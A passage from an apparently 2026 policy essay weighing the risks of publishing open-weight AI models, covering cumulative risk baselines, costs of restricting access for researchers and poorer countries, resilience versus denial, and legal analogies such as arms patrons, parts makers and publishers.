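Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a serious attack by no more than 5%. After 20 such releases, the risk could be about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05²⁰), even if every developer obeyed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this kind of accumulation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic. It is harder to detect because some developers compare a new model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

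Older industries have ways around this problem. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, which is also a comparison but doesn't let risk gradually increase. American aviation rules set an absolute limit. Failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI doesn't have comparable accident statistics to support such a limit.

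For AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert judgement to estimate the risk of each scenario without language models, then estimates how much risk the models add. That baseline does not change when another model is released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against comparing a new model with all those already available, because some of them lack adequate safeguards.

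If the ceiling is 50% above a fixed baseline and each release is 5% above the last, the regulator would refuse the ninth release. Its developer could fairly complain that the model adds about as much as the others did, and that refusing it leaves the first eight in circulation. A shifting baseline is right for predicting what a single refusal would achieve, but a rule that binds every developer should be judged against a fixed baseline, because it affects the whole series.

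The usual calculation understates the risk of even a single release if that release makes the next company less cautious. Developers can loosen their policies. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, records that one developer changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and disclosed this in its change log. The developer may have made the change for reasons other than competition.

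Like open models, drone parts look harmless one at a time, but a drone needs all of its essential parts. A group that can't get an engine, a propeller or a receiver has no drone, so cutting off a scarce part can do far more good than its harmless appearance suggests. Models substitute for one another, so a hacker who already has one good model gains little from a second of the same standard. Withholding a model therefore helps only if nobody has published an equal, and the releases that deserve most attention are those more capable than any model already available to download.

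That is a reason to question part of Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu. It suggests the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. For misuse, open models are better compared with what an attacker can actually use. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, so Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was a big step up from the models everybody else could use.

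Tse and colleagues partly make up for this elsewhere. They say an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since the developer can't monitor its use, and they judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. That is notable for a company that gives its models away, though Zhipu would still decide whether its own model had crossed one.

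### Who would pay

The burden of restricting open models depends mainly on how many models the restriction covers. At first, a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills would not affect most people, because uses such as translation don't require those skills. But general models tend to improve at many subjects together. Unless developers can leave out the virology, the same ban might cover every leading open model within a few years, including those that companies use for translation.

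Treating open models like weapons technology would affect researchers early. Tse and colleagues note that some work on how models reason internally requires the weights, which online services don't provide. Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which approved researchers could download the riskier models, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists, and others could experiment in a closed environment without holding the file. This would work well for a professor at a famous university but less well for an independent researcher or a five-person company with no one to handle the paperwork. Each approved download would also create another chance for the weights to leak.

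The loss could be larger for poorer countries. People can adapt an open model to a language that big companies neglect, and run it where the internet is unreliable. Özcan and colleagues cite a report in which the software site GitHub found a surge in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America in 2024 and linked it indirectly to open AI tools. They also concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness, and that withholding them may be the safest course even though it would leave most of the world without access.

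Nuclear controls compensated states for that kind of loss. States that promised not to build a bomb got help with reactors and radiotherapy, and Robichaud told CyberScoop that this is why most of them support the international inspectorate. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested a similar exchange for AI, in which countries that accepted controls would get easier access to capable models for peaceful work. But a provider can withdraw access to its service, and a government that has seen its neighbours lose banking services under sanctions might well prefer a weaker model that it can keep.

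Dual-use controls already burden honest traders in Yemen. An importer of water pumps whose container lands in Aden instead of Hodeidah has to wait while officers open it, and then pay for a longer journey by road. There seem to be no good figures on how many honest traders lose money this way, but they probably greatly outnumber the smugglers. If 5 containers in 1,000 held drone parts, and officers detained 90% of those and 5% of the rest, they would stop four or five guilty shipments and about 50 innocent ones.

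Whether that is acceptable depends on what the parts would have been used for, and people in the cities that the drones hit may think it is. Vetting the users of a model would probably give less protection for the same trouble, because an importer can show an inspector the pump, but a downloader can't show what he will do with a file next year or whom he will give it to.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object on principle to controls on the makers of tools instead of the people who misuse them. They think such controls need a stronger justification, especially when they are precautionary or imposed by presidential decree. This is a fair test, but existing laws often fail it with little protest. Banks, for example, must check their customers even though few of them launder money. Instead of licensing, Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer to presume a developer partly liable if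 someone used its model to cause great harm, and let the company choose its own precautions. The developer of an open model would have to take nearly all of those precautions before release.

### Defenders and resilience

Denying access to open models could also deprive defenders of tools. Kapoor and Narayanan often cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the internet survived because defenders used fuzzers too, and defenders know their own systems better than intruders do. In a 2025 essay, they add that if everyone relied on a few closed models, one flaw could expose every product built on them, as worms once spread widely because so many computers ran Windows.

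Supporters of open models admit that the early internet was rough. For a time teenagers could bring down leading websites, and hospitals, schools and small government agencies could be in a similar position now. A fuzzer finds a crash that a skilled person must then study, while GLM-5.3 can sometimes produce a working attack. Open models help defenders at organisations with security staff, but a hospital without any would probably benefit more from security companies getting a head start than from a free model.

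Defenders have fewer options in biology than in software, because they can't protect people from a new virus with an update. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practice, and that governments can screen DNA orders whether or not AI was involved. Screening is a good idea, but it has to work better than it did in the test with the 1918 influenza virus.

Measures like screening belong to what both of their essays call *resilience*, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They think resilience should replace denial as the main strategy, but acknowledge that American governments have done little about it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want resilience, and describe denial as a way to gain time for it. If governments don't do the work, that time is wasted and there is hardly any alternative to denial. Both camps therefore need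 the same hospital upgrades and laboratory checks, even though they disagree about open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that promoting open releases is a bet. It helps if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a far more powerful AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice suits published weights much less well than subsidies, because a government can end a subsidy or stop later releases but can't take back weights already published. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to stay widely available. If they are right about availability, attempts to deny access will mostly fail, but the faster models improve, the more harm a mistaken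 release could do.

### Patron, parts maker or publisher?

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can regulate. A developer's obligations to the rest of the world depend partly on whom it resembles when it publishes a model.

A state patron chooses the group it arms and wants it to succeed. It has a duty not to arm a group that it expects to attack civilians, but it is not legally responsible for everything the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for the rebels' own crimes because it did not have effective control of their operations. The comparison with a state patron fits Alibaba and OpenAI poorly, because they don't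 choose who downloads their models and gain nothing from an armed group's victory. It would fit a company that fine-tuned a model for a militia.

A drone engine maker sells a useful product to strangers. It should keep records, look into suspicious orders and stop selling to a buyer once it has reason to think the engines end up in weapons. American export rules treat a seller who ignores obvious warning signs as if it knew about the misuse. Most developers of open models would accept that they also supply a useful product to strangers, but the engine maker's duties depend on repeated sales. If a developer learns in March that an armed group is using the model it released in January, it can't cut off the supply, because the group already has a copy. It can still consider that misuse before publishing a stronger version, and it can refuse the group paid hosting or technical help.

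A textbook publisher has the lightest duty. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet, and Congress later passed a narrower law covering people who knowingly help a crime. An appeals court drew a similar line in 1997, when it let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. On this view, a developer may publish almost anything that it doesn't intend for criminals.

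Comparing open model weights to a textbook was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly explained things, but the comparison gets worse as models carry out longer tasks by themselves. Anyone can copy either one, and nobody can take back the copies. But a textbook's reader has to do the work, while an AI agent can do some of it for its user.

Publishers of security tools may be a closer match than any of the three. They give strangers working software that can attack as well as defend, and they can't take it back. Their profession normally expects a researcher who finds a flaw to tell the software's maker before publishing it, and Google's security team allows 90 days for a repair. A developer whose model can find and exploit flaws could likewise give defenders access to it, and enough time to repair what it finds, before releasing the weights. Zhipu's short delay before publishing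 GLM-5.3 was a step in that direction.
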